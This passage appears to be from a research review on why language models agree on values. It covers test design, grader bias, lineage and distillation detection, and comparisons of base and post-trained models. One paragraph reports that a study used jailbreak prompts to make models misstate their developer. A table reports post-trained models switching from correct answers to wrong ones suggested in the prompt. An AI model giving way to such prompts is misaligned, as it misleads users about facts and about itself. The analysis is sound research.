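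Two models that refuse the same requests can therefore have similar rankings of 265 values. Refusing harmful requests is a real disposition that developers train into models, but the test counts this one disposition many times. Base models are a particular problem because they may comply with almost anything or not answer as an assistant at all.

Sun and colleagues wrote a revised test, with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and example responses that contain no refusals. Rankings on the new test still correlated with the old refusal scores, probably because a model that favours one safety-related value tends to favour the others, even when no refusals are involved. An investigator can run both versions. If two models are similar only on the original, the shared value is probably a willingness to refuse. If they are similar on both, the cause could still be one broad tendency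 towards caution rather than hundreds of separate values.

### The same question in a different setting

Researchers usually check that a value profile stays the same when they reword the question or reorder the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task in which the question came up. Five models made the same choices when asked directly and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

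In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having better "vibes" or being more democratic. Their choices differed significantly between any two settings in 37% of the comparisons. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37%. For that model, rewording produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of sampling did so in 5%.

Trhlik and colleagues then fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done with 500. Rankings from different settings correlated at 0.96 on average, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The high correlation again comes largely from easy comparisons, such as between saving a life and going into debt. The implied exchange rates between outcomes were less stable. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.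 In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when asked directly.

Models that agree in one setting, such as a direct question, may share a response to that setting rather than a preference they would show elsewhere. All five models favoured richer countries more when asked directly than they did on average across settings, and all five shifted towards poorer countries in the video script.

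The remedy is to measure every model in several settings and compare how similar different models are within a setting with how similar each model is to itself across settings. If two models' profiles are more alike when both write school essays than either model's profiles are between a school essay and a Reddit post, the setting influences the profile more than which model is writing. An explanation of the similarity then has to account for how models respond to school essays.

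### When one model writes or grades the test

Language models now write many value questions and grade many of the answers. If a grader misgrades certain answers in the same way for every model, it adds the same error to every profile, which raises their cosine similarity. Centring on the models' average would remove this error, but also any values the models really share.

Graders can also favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, since more accurate models also resembled the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only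 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). In a study of values, such a judge could make models from its own family look more alike than they are.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes between the bias a model introduces by writing a test and the bias it introduces by grading one, and warns that the two may compound when one model does both. Sun and colleagues' test could have the first kind of bias, because Claude 4 Opus wrote every example response. Huang and colleagues divided the writing between GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, then checked whether four of the models preferred either writer's options and found no systematic preference.

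The choice of grader matters more on some tests than on others. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges. On one benchmark, three different models came first depending on the judge, while on another, four of the five judges produced the same ranking. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same 200 outputs. All three ranked the models identically, and none significantly favoured its own family.

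Agreement among model graders from different companies rules out a quirk of one grader, but not a bias they all share. If language models have similar values, a panel of them may well make the same mistakes in judging values. Human graders can test for this by scoring a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

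## Comparing released models and establishing which are related

Once an investigator has ruled out chance and the test itself as explanations for the agreement, the easiest next step, which requires no training, is to check whether related models agree more than unrelated ones. The investigator collects value profiles from many released models, computes the similarity of every pair, and sorts the pairs by whether both models come from the same lineage, meaning they descend from one pretraining run.

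Suppose that centred profiles correlate at 0.40 on average within lineages and at −0.05 between them. The gap would show that models in a lineage share something that other models lack, but not whether it comes from their pretraining text, their training recipe or a teacher model. It also wouldn't explain what all the models have in common.

### A regression over 106 models

A regression extends the comparison to several characteristics at once. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues set one up for the 106 models whose values they had compared with those of survey respondents. For each of the ten Schwartz values, the equation is

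v = β₀ + β₁ log(N) + β₂ stage + β₃ family + ε

Here v is the model's score when it answers directly, with no added context, and N is its number of parameters. Stage is 0 for a base model and 1 for a chat model, and family is a brand such as GPT, Qwen or Llama. In principle, β₂ is the difference in score between chat and base models of the same size and family.

The paper prints the equation but not the fitted coefficients, so it gives no estimate of how much size, stage or family matters. Its tables partly fill this gap by listing how far 24 Qwen and Llama models were from the human average, on a two-dimensional map of the ten values, before and after post-training. Post-training moved 13 of them further away and 11 closer. For example, Qwen3 0.6B's distance rose from 2.4 to 10.6, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 6.4 to 0.9.

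The map reduces ten dimensions to two and can distort distances, so the individual figures are rough. But if post-training moves models in opposite directions, a single β₂ averages the movements and could be near zero even when post-training changes every model greatly. An investigator can give each family its own stage effect, though each would then be estimated from only a few models.

The stage effect can also include the effects of other differences between models. The only GPT base models that Zhang and colleagues list are versions of GPT-2, from 2019. Comparing them with GPT-5 measures the effect of post-training combined with the effects of years of changes in data, size and method.

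### What a family label contains

A family coefficient is even harder to interpret. Qwen and Llama differ in developer, pretraining text, post-training recipes, any teacher models used, release dates and range of capability, and the coefficient combines the effects of all these differences.

Zhang and colleagues report that post-training moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average but moved earlier Llama models in a different direction. They conclude that the post-training recipe, not the base model, determines the direction. But Alibaba and Meta each applied their own recipe to their own base models, so the directions might differ because the base models respond differently to the same recipe.

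Controlling for size helps only where families include models of similar size, but there it can change which models look related. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B have the same three highest values in the same order (achievement, benevolence and hedonism), and they lie 0.68 and 0.70 from the human average in the full ten-dimensional space. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B lie 0.89 and 0.91 from it. On this measure, these four models pair up by size rather than developer. But Qwen2.5 14B is closer to the human average than the 7B model, at 0.77, so size alone doesn't explain the distances.

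A model's brand can also differ from its lineage. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 share a brand but come from different pretraining runs. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning a Llama model on the outputs of its own R1 model, so it has a Llama lineage and a DeepSeek teacher. An investigator should record lineage, recipe, teacher and release date separately wherever developers have documented them. Models whose teacher comes from another lineage are especially useful, because lineage and teacher can predict different values.

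### Pairs that share a model

The large number of pairs makes these comparisons look more precise than they are. The 38 models that Tieman and Markou studied form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. If one model gives erratic answers, all 37 of its similarity scores drop.

Their formula for the similarity of two models, xᵢⱼ = μ + gᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ, shows how much this can matter. Say that the model effects g and the pair effects e both have a standard deviation of 0.05. A single similarity then has a standard deviation of 0.087, and treating the 703 pairs as independent gives their average a standard error of 0.087 / √703 = 0.003. But the average really depends on only 38 model effects, each of which enters through both members of a pair. The correct standard error is

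√(4 × 0.05² / 38 + 0.05² / 703) = 0.016

which is five times as large.

Resampling whole models corrects for this. The investigator draws 38 models at random with replacement, recomputes the result from the pairs among them, and repeats this many times. Tieman and Markou did so 2,000 times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

To test whether lineage makes any difference, the investigator can instead keep the table of similarities fixed, shuffle the lineage labels among the models, and recompute the gap between within-lineage and between-lineage pairs after each shuffle. If 1% of shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Shuffling labels among pairs rather than models would bring back the original error. The test also needs enough models. Six models can be split into two lineages of three in only ten ways, so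 the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however large the gap.

The same problem arises with model families. A dozen Qwen models should not be counted as a dozen independent developers, so a claim about developers in general requires resampling whole families.

### Reconstructing family trees

All these comparisons depend on knowing which models are related, and developers often keep that secret. If a company quietly trains its model on a rival's outputs, an investigator will count the two models as unrelated.

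*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics to infer relationships between models from their outputs alone. Geneticists compare populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. PhyloLM treats each model as a population, the opening of a text as a gene, and the possible continuations as its variants.

1. **Choose the openings.** Yax and colleagues cut off lines of mathematical text or computer code after 20 to 100 characters and used 128 of these fragments. A famous phrase would be useless, since every model would complete it the same way.
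2. **Collect continuations.** Each model continues each opening 32 times, and only the first four characters count. Models divide text into tokens differently, so comparing first tokens could make identical words look different.
3. **Compute similarities.** Let P₁(a|g) be the share of model 1's continuations of opening g that start with the characters a. The similarity of two models, summed over all openings and continuations, is S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)² ).
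4. **Build a tree.** The distance between two models is −log S. An algorithm called neighbour joining repeatedly links the two closest branches, after adjusting for how far each is from all the others.

The formula in the third step is cosine similarity again, applied to continuations instead of utilities. Suppose one opening has two possible continuations. One model picks the first 75% of the time, and the other picks it 50% of the time. Then S = 0.5 / √(0.625 × 0.5) = 0.89, and the distance is 0.11.

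The full procedure takes 4,096 short queries per model, or about a tenth of the text needed to run the MMLU exam. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models. For five models derived from Mistral 7B, the tree built from mathematical openings matched the documented one exactly. With code openings, the branches were right but the algorithm put the root in the wrong place. Across the larger set, most models grouped with their families.

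The trees can mislead because biologists' trees assume that common ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B is still available, and it appears at the tip of a branch beside its own descendants. Chat services also add hidden text to a user's prompt, so their models may be continuing different text from what the tester entered. Yax and colleagues could avoid this problem for only 14 of the 45 closed models.

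The greatest difficulty in using PhyloLM to trace shared values is that models can be close without being related. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models lie near one another in its tree, although three separate organisations developed them, each using a version of Common Crawl. PhyloLM's distances can therefore reflect overlapping pretraining text as well as descent. The distances also predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores, even for model families left out when fitting the prediction, so a short distance may partly reflect similar capability.

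### Measuring resemblance by compression

Tieman and Markou took a different approach, which they call inferred generative-process diversity. It rests on the idea that two texts built in similar ways should compress well together. They gave the 38 models 100 open-ended requests and compared up to 50 pairs of responses per request for each pair of models. For responses x and y, with C standing for compressed size, the distance is

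NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes when joined, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If they share so much that the joined text compresses to 520 bytes, the distance is 0.24.

Texts can also seem close just because they have similar lengths and use similar characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance did not predict. This remainder reflects the order and structure of the text.

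They then tested whether this measure predicts which pairs of models give the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. More diverse pairs shared fewer mistakes. With the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their responses held fixed, the correlation averaged −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. Removing each model's general tendency to resemble others strengthened the average to −0.26, so the measure captures something about particular pairs.

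This is evidence that structural resemblance on one task carries over to another. However, the outcome measured was mistakes, and the study does not show that values follow the same pattern. The measure also does not identify an ancestor. Tieman and Markou note that it can reflect a model's weights, post-training, prompt or sampling settings, and they suggest shared training data and distillation only as possible reasons for the low diversity they found.

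### From similar answers to suspected teachers

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, January 2025) was an early attempt to detect distillation specifically. One of its two tests used jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's usual restrictions, to make the model misstate who built it. In the other, a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how closely a model's answers resembled GPT-4o's.

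On the identity test, base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families falsely identified themselves as another known model in 16% to 29% of attempts, compared with 0% to 8% for their post-trained versions. Lee and colleagues concluded that base models show more distillation than aligned ones.

A simpler explanation is that the public web contains a lot of chatbot text, which a base model learns to continue, and post-training then teaches the model its own name. Lee and colleagues also mention the web as a likely source. Learning a new name does not necessarily undo anything else the model learned. Microsoft's Phi-4, which they describe as designed for distillation from GPT, mostly named Microsoft as its developer or co-developer and did not have the highest score. Models can also invent a false name. Llama, Gemini and GPT models all answered when asked who developed "PersonGPT", which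 does not exist.

A more basic weakness of the similarity test is that a high score can have causes other than distillation. Lee and colleagues did find that distillation can raise the score. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, its similarity score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. But on mathematics problems, R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, while six models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored only 3.24 to 3.78 for similarity to R1. If the score measured distillation, R1 would have been distilled more heavily from o1-preview than those six models were from R1. A more likely explanation is that strong models resemble each other on mathematics because they solve the problems correctly.

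In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, each on the outputs of one of five teacher models, and tested whether text similarity could match each student with its teacher. Similarity was almost useless, with an average score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In one case, the student's answers were closer to those of Llama 3 70B than to those of its actual teacher, Llama 3 8B.

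Grammar was a better clue to which teacher a model was distilled from. Wadhwa and colleagues recorded common sequences of four parts of speech, such as a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a verb. A classifier using these patterns identified the teacher correctly roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. They caution that teachers trained on the same data may leave the same patterns in their students' writing.

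### Comparing a student with its earlier version

The best results so far come from looking at how a model changed. In July 2026, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared a suspected student with a reference model, usually an earlier version from the same lineage. They had each candidate teacher answer a set of prompts. They then measured how well the student and the reference predicted those answers, using the average loss per token, which is lower when a model finds the text more predictable:

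score = reference's loss − student's loss

The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. Suppose that candidate A's answers have a loss of 1.0 under the reference and 0.7 under the student, while candidate B's have losses of 0.6 and 0.5. The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but so does the reference, because B's text is easier to predict. The student's loss is 0.3 lower than the reference's on A's answers and only 0.1 lower on B's, so A has the higher score.

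Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and kept the 19 whose performance improved. They also tested seven released models known to have learned from R1. The method needs the student's token probabilities, which in practice limits it mostly to open models.

| Condition | How often the method identified the true teacher |
|---|---|
| 19 students trained by the researchers, four candidates | Every time |
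| The same students, without a reference model | Only 2 of the 7 taught by Llama 3.3 70B, and none of the other 12 |
| Seven released students of R1, ten candidates | Every time |
| The released students, using R1's final answers without its reasoning | Never |
| Four students trained with an unusual prompt format | 2 of 4, or 3 of 4 after adding examples of the student's own writing |

The test needs a good reference model. For post-trained Llama students that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B, replacing the post-trained reference with a base model reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. The failure without reasoning also matters because many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all.

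Ranking candidates always produces a winner, even when the real teacher is not on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore identified the winner as the teacher only if its lead over the runner-up passed a threshold. This threshold gave the right answer in 85.5% of the controlled cases but only 53.6% of cases involving released models. After they refitted it using other students of R1, accuracy rose to 92.9%.

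The main difficulty was identifying teachers that had not been used to set the threshold. In the controlled cases, accuracy was 82.9% when the threshold was set without the student being tested, but only 60.5% when it was set without the teacher. A stricter test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only 1 of the 7 students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out long reasoning. When the true teacher was left out of both the candidate list and calibration, the test wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases.

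Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed training. They compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with a preview version released before R1, and R1 ranked first among the candidates. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also strongly favored the unusual typographic characters that o1 tends to use. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used the much older GPT-2 XL as a reference and consider the result highly uncertain.

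The researchers call these cases preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, employs one of the researchers and contributed funding. If the QwQ finding is correct, R1 may have influenced Olmo 3 Think both directly and through QwQ-32B, because Olmo 3 Think learned from both models' responses.

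### The accusations of 2026

Companies that sell access to models can also use their records of who sent which queries as evidence. Rawat and colleagues list request details and linked internet addresses among the signals these companies use. In 2026, Google reported that attackers had sent more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to clone Gemini.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

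Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Query records are valuable because they don't depend on how similar two models' answers are. They show that someone collected text, but not which model was trained on it. The dispute is also about capability, and a student model could acquire a teacher's skill at mathematics without adopting its values. Even if all the accusations are true, Chinese companies' use of American models would not explain why GPT and Claude models agree with each other.

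### Arguing in a circle

It is easy to argue in a circle by inferring distillation from similar outputs and then using it to explain the similarity. Lee and colleagues come close to doing this when they treat similarity to GPT-4o as a measure of distillation and also warn that distillation makes models more alike. Their measure will always rank the models most similar to GPT-4o as the most distilled, whatever caused the similarity.

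Measuring relatedness and values on different material avoids circularity. For example, an investigator could compute PhyloLM distances on computer code and test whether they predict similarity in answers to questions about poverty. A positive result would not be true by definition, but it could still come from overlapping pretraining text, which can affect both code and values.

Sources such as published training data, query records and release dates are better evidence than the models' outputs. For example, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the QwQ preview of November 2024 could not have been trained on the finished model's outputs, but the QwQ-32B of March 2025 could have been.

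That order of events allows a direct test of whether QwQ-32B took on R1's values. If it did, its value profile should be closer to R1's than the preview's was. It should also have moved further towards R1 than towards other assistants of the same period. Without that second comparison, the investigator might attribute to R1 a change that many developers were making independently.

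## Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

The proposed test of QwQ-32B compares two versions of a model to see what changed between them. An investigator can test all of post-training the same way, because several developers release both a base model and the assistant they made from it. With pairs from several lineages, the investigator can check whether the post-trained models' values are closer to one another than the base models' values are. If the base models agree just as closely, the agreement came before post-training. If only the post-trained models agree, post-training produced or revealed the agreement, through either similar training methods or a shared teacher.

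### Measuring pairs from several lineages

1. **Choose the pairs.** Each base model should be the exact one from which the developer made the assistant, and every pair should come from a different pretraining run. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3, an open assistant built on the same Llama base model, count as one lineage.
2. **Measure every model twice.** The investigator uses the same elicitation throughout, with a separate set of comparisons between the same outcomes each time.
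3. **Compare the models.** The average similarity among the base models is subtracted from the average similarity among the post-trained models.
4. **Compare the movements.** Subtracting each base model's profile from its post-trained version's profile gives the direction in which post-training moved it. This can reveal a shift common to all the recipes, which the distances between models would miss.

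The second measurement is needed because base models often answer less consistently, and noise makes profiles look less alike. The observed correlation between models A and B is roughly

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where a model's reliability is the correlation between its two measurements. Suppose that the true correlation between two lineages is 0.8 both before and after post-training. If reliability is 0.5 for the base models and 0.95 for the post-trained ones, the observed correlations will be 0.40 and 0.76. Post-training will seem to have nearly doubled the agreement, when all it did was make the answers more consistent. Dividing each observed correlation by the square root recovers the 0.8.

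Percentages can also make models look as if they have converged when they haven't. Suppose three base models choose lower poverty over the $500,000 in 55%, 60% and 65% of tries, and their post-trained versions do so in 90%, 92% and 94%. The range shrinks from 10 points to 4. But when we convert the percentages to scaled utility differences with the Thurstonian model, the range is 0.26 before post-training and 0.27 after, so all three models moved a long way in the same direction without getting any closer together.

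*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compares base and post-trained models on choices between a cultural norm and a personal preference. In one scenario, a dinner guest in India can wait for the host, as custom expects, or start while the food is hot. Post-training moved Llama 3.1 8B strongly towards allowing the preference and Qwen3 4B slightly the same way, while Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B moved towards following the norm. Post-training did not lead the developers' models to a common answer on this question, since Llama ended up as the most permissive model in the study and Mistral almost always followed the norm.

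Zhang and colleagues attribute the tight clustering of advanced models in their survey to current alignment practices. However, the distances they list for base and chat versions measure how far each model is from the human average. Two models can be equally far from that average but on opposite sides of it, so these distances can't show whether post-training brought the models closer together.

### Getting a base model to answer

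A base model may not be answering the question at all. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) make this argument about tests of reasoning. A base model learns to produce likely text, and likely text includes wrong answers. A textbook may print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a base model could continue a quiz question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. Chan and colleagues found deliberate examples of faulty reasoning in the pretraining data of an Olmo model. They conclude that researchers can't assume a base model's output is an attempt at the right answer, or that findings about base models apply to post-trained ones.

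Value questions have no right answer, but they pose a similar problem because the base model can continue the text as many different people. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences about American politics. The base model continued a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union in the first person plural. It also called abortion access a right and predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster. Averaging such answers gives a profile of the voices that the prompts happened to elicit.

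Researchers have four main ways of getting usable measurements, each with its own bias.

A **few-shot prompt** shows the base model several completed examples before the real question. The examples fix the format of the answer but also influence its content. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked for metaphors about time after showing three sample metaphors on other topics. With common samples, 82% of the answers compared time to a river. With less conventional ones, 27% did, although neither set mentioned a river. In a study of values, the examples should be neutral choices, such as which of two numbers is larger, with A and B correct equally often. The investigator should also repeat the test with several sets of examples.

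Reading **answer probabilities** avoids interpreting generated text. The investigator looks up the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, rescales them to add up to 100%, and averages the results over both orders of the options. If A gets 3% and B gets 1%, the rescaled preference for A is 75%, even though the model gave 96% of the probability to other tokens. A study should therefore report the total probability on the answer letters along with the preference.

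*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, measuring the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. In three model families, post-trained models nearly always predicted people less well than their base models did, with an average standardized difference of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Overconfidence, which lowers a model's score when it puts nearly all its probability on one answer and people vary, doesn't fully explain this result, because the post-trained models' top choices also matched people's responses less often. The results show that post-training moved models away from human responses, but not whether it moved them in the same direction.

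With **assistant-style framing**, the prompt begins as if a chatbot were already replying. Fortier and colleagues used "Sure! Happy to help." The framing makes a base model's output easier to compare with an assistant's. But it also leads the model to imitate assistants, which it may have learned to do from transcripts of other developers' chatbots. The resulting profile could therefore reflect those chatbots' post-training.

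An **internal probe** doesn't require the model to answer a question, but a model can represent a distinction without favouring either side. Finding separate patterns for loyalty and fairness in a base model would not show which one the model would choose.

The investigator needs to test the post-trained model with the same method used on the base model. Testing the post-trained model with and without its usual chat format separates the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt. If two methods give different results about whether the base models are alike, the base models have no single value profile on those questions, and the comparison can't show whether the models came to agree before or during post-training.

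### Repeated metaphors before and after fine-tuning

Fortier and colleagues used several of these methods in three experiments to argue that models' repetitiveness begins in pretraining and that post-training only reveals or amplifies it.

The first study followed two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through post-training. At each stage, it sampled 50 responses from each model to each of the 100 requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study and computed the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request. After SFT, similarity was 0.79 and 0.81 for the Olmo models and 0.71 and 0.73 for the Tülu models. By the end of post-training, it was 0.81 to 0.84 for all four. Most of the requests that produced the most uniform responses after SFT also did so at the end.

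This doesn't show that the similarity existed before SFT, because Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison. The 0.71 figure also isn't especially high, since it is about the median similarity of responses with different ideas in the reanalysis of the *Artificial Hivemind* data. The two values are only roughly comparable because the models differ, but they suggest that the early Tülu figures could reflect a common topic and style more than repeated ideas.

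In the second experiment, Fortier and colleagues used SFT to train the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instruction examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, and 30 examples that taught the format "[topic] is a [something]". The 30 examples left out the five test topics and the images the researchers expected. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of them, although nothing in the fine-tuning data had suggested that image.

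They next added one metaphor per topic to the data, in four separate versions:

- When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.
- When it used the second most common image, the effect was generally weaker.
- When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers.
- When it used an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it. Time remained a river in 48% of answers.

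In most runs, Fortier and colleagues used less compute by training only a small set of added weights, but full fine-tuning gave similar results. They conclude from these results that SFT can amplify a pattern but not introduce one.

Their own follow-up contradicts the second half of that conclusion. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the data, or in about 0.5% to 0.7% of the training examples. The same share of the 2.3 million SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think would be roughly 12,000 to 16,000, and a developer could easily include that many examples in which an assistant is modest about its own interests.

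Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a strong test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. This is a fair point about rivers, which few developers would deliberately teach, but it is weaker for values, because developers write guidelines about them and select many examples that follow those guidelines. The experiment shows that an implausible idea needs more repetition than a familiar one, but it doesn't establish a limit on what post-training can add.

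In the third experiment, they prompted three base models directly. A plain prompt produced varied metaphors for time, including a rubber band and a worm. Few-shot examples and assistant-style framing made the answers much more uniform. The table shows each base model's most common image under assistant-style framing and its share of the answers. It also shows Llama's most common image after the 30 format examples.

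| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

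These figures are good evidence that a model can be repetitive without post-training. But Fortier and colleagues mainly measured how much each model repeats itself, not how much different models agree. Two metaphors about time from the Llama base model share an image at least 76% of the time (0.87²). One from Llama and one from Olmo share an image at most 24% of the time, because each model strongly favours a different image.

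The base models agree on metaphors for doubt and language, so some agreement between models probably predates post-training. Post-training may have increased agreement on metaphors for time. Fortier and colleagues print one response to "Write a metaphor involving time" from each of their four models at each of three post-training stages, and all twelve compare time to a river. Three of the twelve come from Olmo 3 7B, whose base model more often compared time to a thief. Single responses to a different prompt are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier finding that models usually compare time to a river.

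Fine-tuning also changed Llama's favourite on three of the five topics, though the training data covered none of them. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several strong associations, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one appears. If so, both images of time could come from pretraining, and the agreement on rivers would depend on different training recipes bringing out the same image. The same could be true of values if a base model can write convincingly as both a selfless assistant and an ambitious one.

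### Moral and political concepts in base models

Probes offer more direct evidence that base models have the raw material for values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven base models and their post-trained versions from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. It looked for the five concerns of moral foundations theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

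For each concern, the researchers wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios and averaged the model's activations on them. They subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction in the model's activation space. They then compared how far along this direction Reddit posts lay when people had labelled them with that concern and when they had not. Their measure of separation is zero if the two groups have the same distribution.

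All 35 combinations of base model and concern showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71. In the weakest cases, the probe scored just over 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. Every base model had therefore learned to distinguish the five concerns during pretraining, though sometimes only weakly.

Post-training affected the distinctions differently in each model family. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation for care rose by 0.35, and in Mistral 7B the separation for sanctity rose by 0.25. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five separations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34. Yu and colleagues also pushed the models' activations along these directions and recorded their answers to a moral questionnaire. Post-training increased the effect of the same push on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and reduced it on the Qwen models.

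So the moral distinctions came from pretraining, while post-training affected how clearly models drew them and how much the distinctions influenced answers. Neither result shows which concern a model ranks highest, because a model may recognize a violation without objecting to it, just as a historian may know exactly what counts as sacrilege without minding it.

Tam studied political distinctions in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a probe on 190,491 tweets to separate those by Republican members of Congress from those by Democratic members, then applied it to the models' activations on 84 unfinished sentences. The scores spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the post-trained one. The base model's text favored one side, while the post-trained model's text listed several perspectives.

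Tam also identified five internal features that responded to recognizable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. All five were inactive in the post-trained model on all 84 prompts. When Tam artificially added two of these features, one at a time, during writing, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke with one feature and a moral imperative with the other. The post-trained model's text stayed balanced both times. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from what the model writes.

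The part of this argument about the base model is less secure. Tam trained the probe on the post-trained model's activations and notes that the base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic without a probe trained on its own activations. The clearest evidence of partisanship in the base model is its text, which took both sides. This suggests that the base model had several political voices and that post-training replaced them with one cautious voice.

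If several developers train for the same caution, their assistants will agree in open-ended political writing even if their base models have different leanings. Forced-choice questionnaires don't allow a balanced reply, and Tam argues that this may be why such questionnaires often show a left-wing lean. An investigator should compare base and post-trained models in both formats, because agreement on staying neutral could have a different source from agreement on which side to pick when a neutral answer isn't allowed.

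### Responses to biasing cues

The strongest evidence for post-training comes from Gupta and colleagues, who found that the base models they tested rarely switched from a correct answer to a wrong one suggested in the prompt. Their main comparison counts switches, which exaggerates the contrast because the base models also had far fewer usable answers. A fairer measure is the share of usable cases in which the model switched. The table counts a case as usable if the model first answered correctly and then either kept its answer or gave the suggested one.

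| Family | Usable cases, base | Switched, base | Usable cases, post-trained | Switched, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 | 0.3% | 12,686 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 | 1.6% | 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,437 | 6.6% | 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3,707 | 7.6% | 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,248 | 54% | 15,583 | 24% |

By this measure, the Mistral base model switched about 13% as often as its post-trained version, compared with 1.7% when only switches are counted. The difference between base and post-trained models remains large in the first four families. But the usable questions differ between the two versions of a model, and some comparisons had almost no base-model data. When the cue was a misleading argument, the Llama base model had 41 usable cases and the OLMo base model had none, while post-trained Llama had 1,351. Comparing only the questions that both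 versions answer correctly without a cue would remove the difference in difficulty between their question sets.

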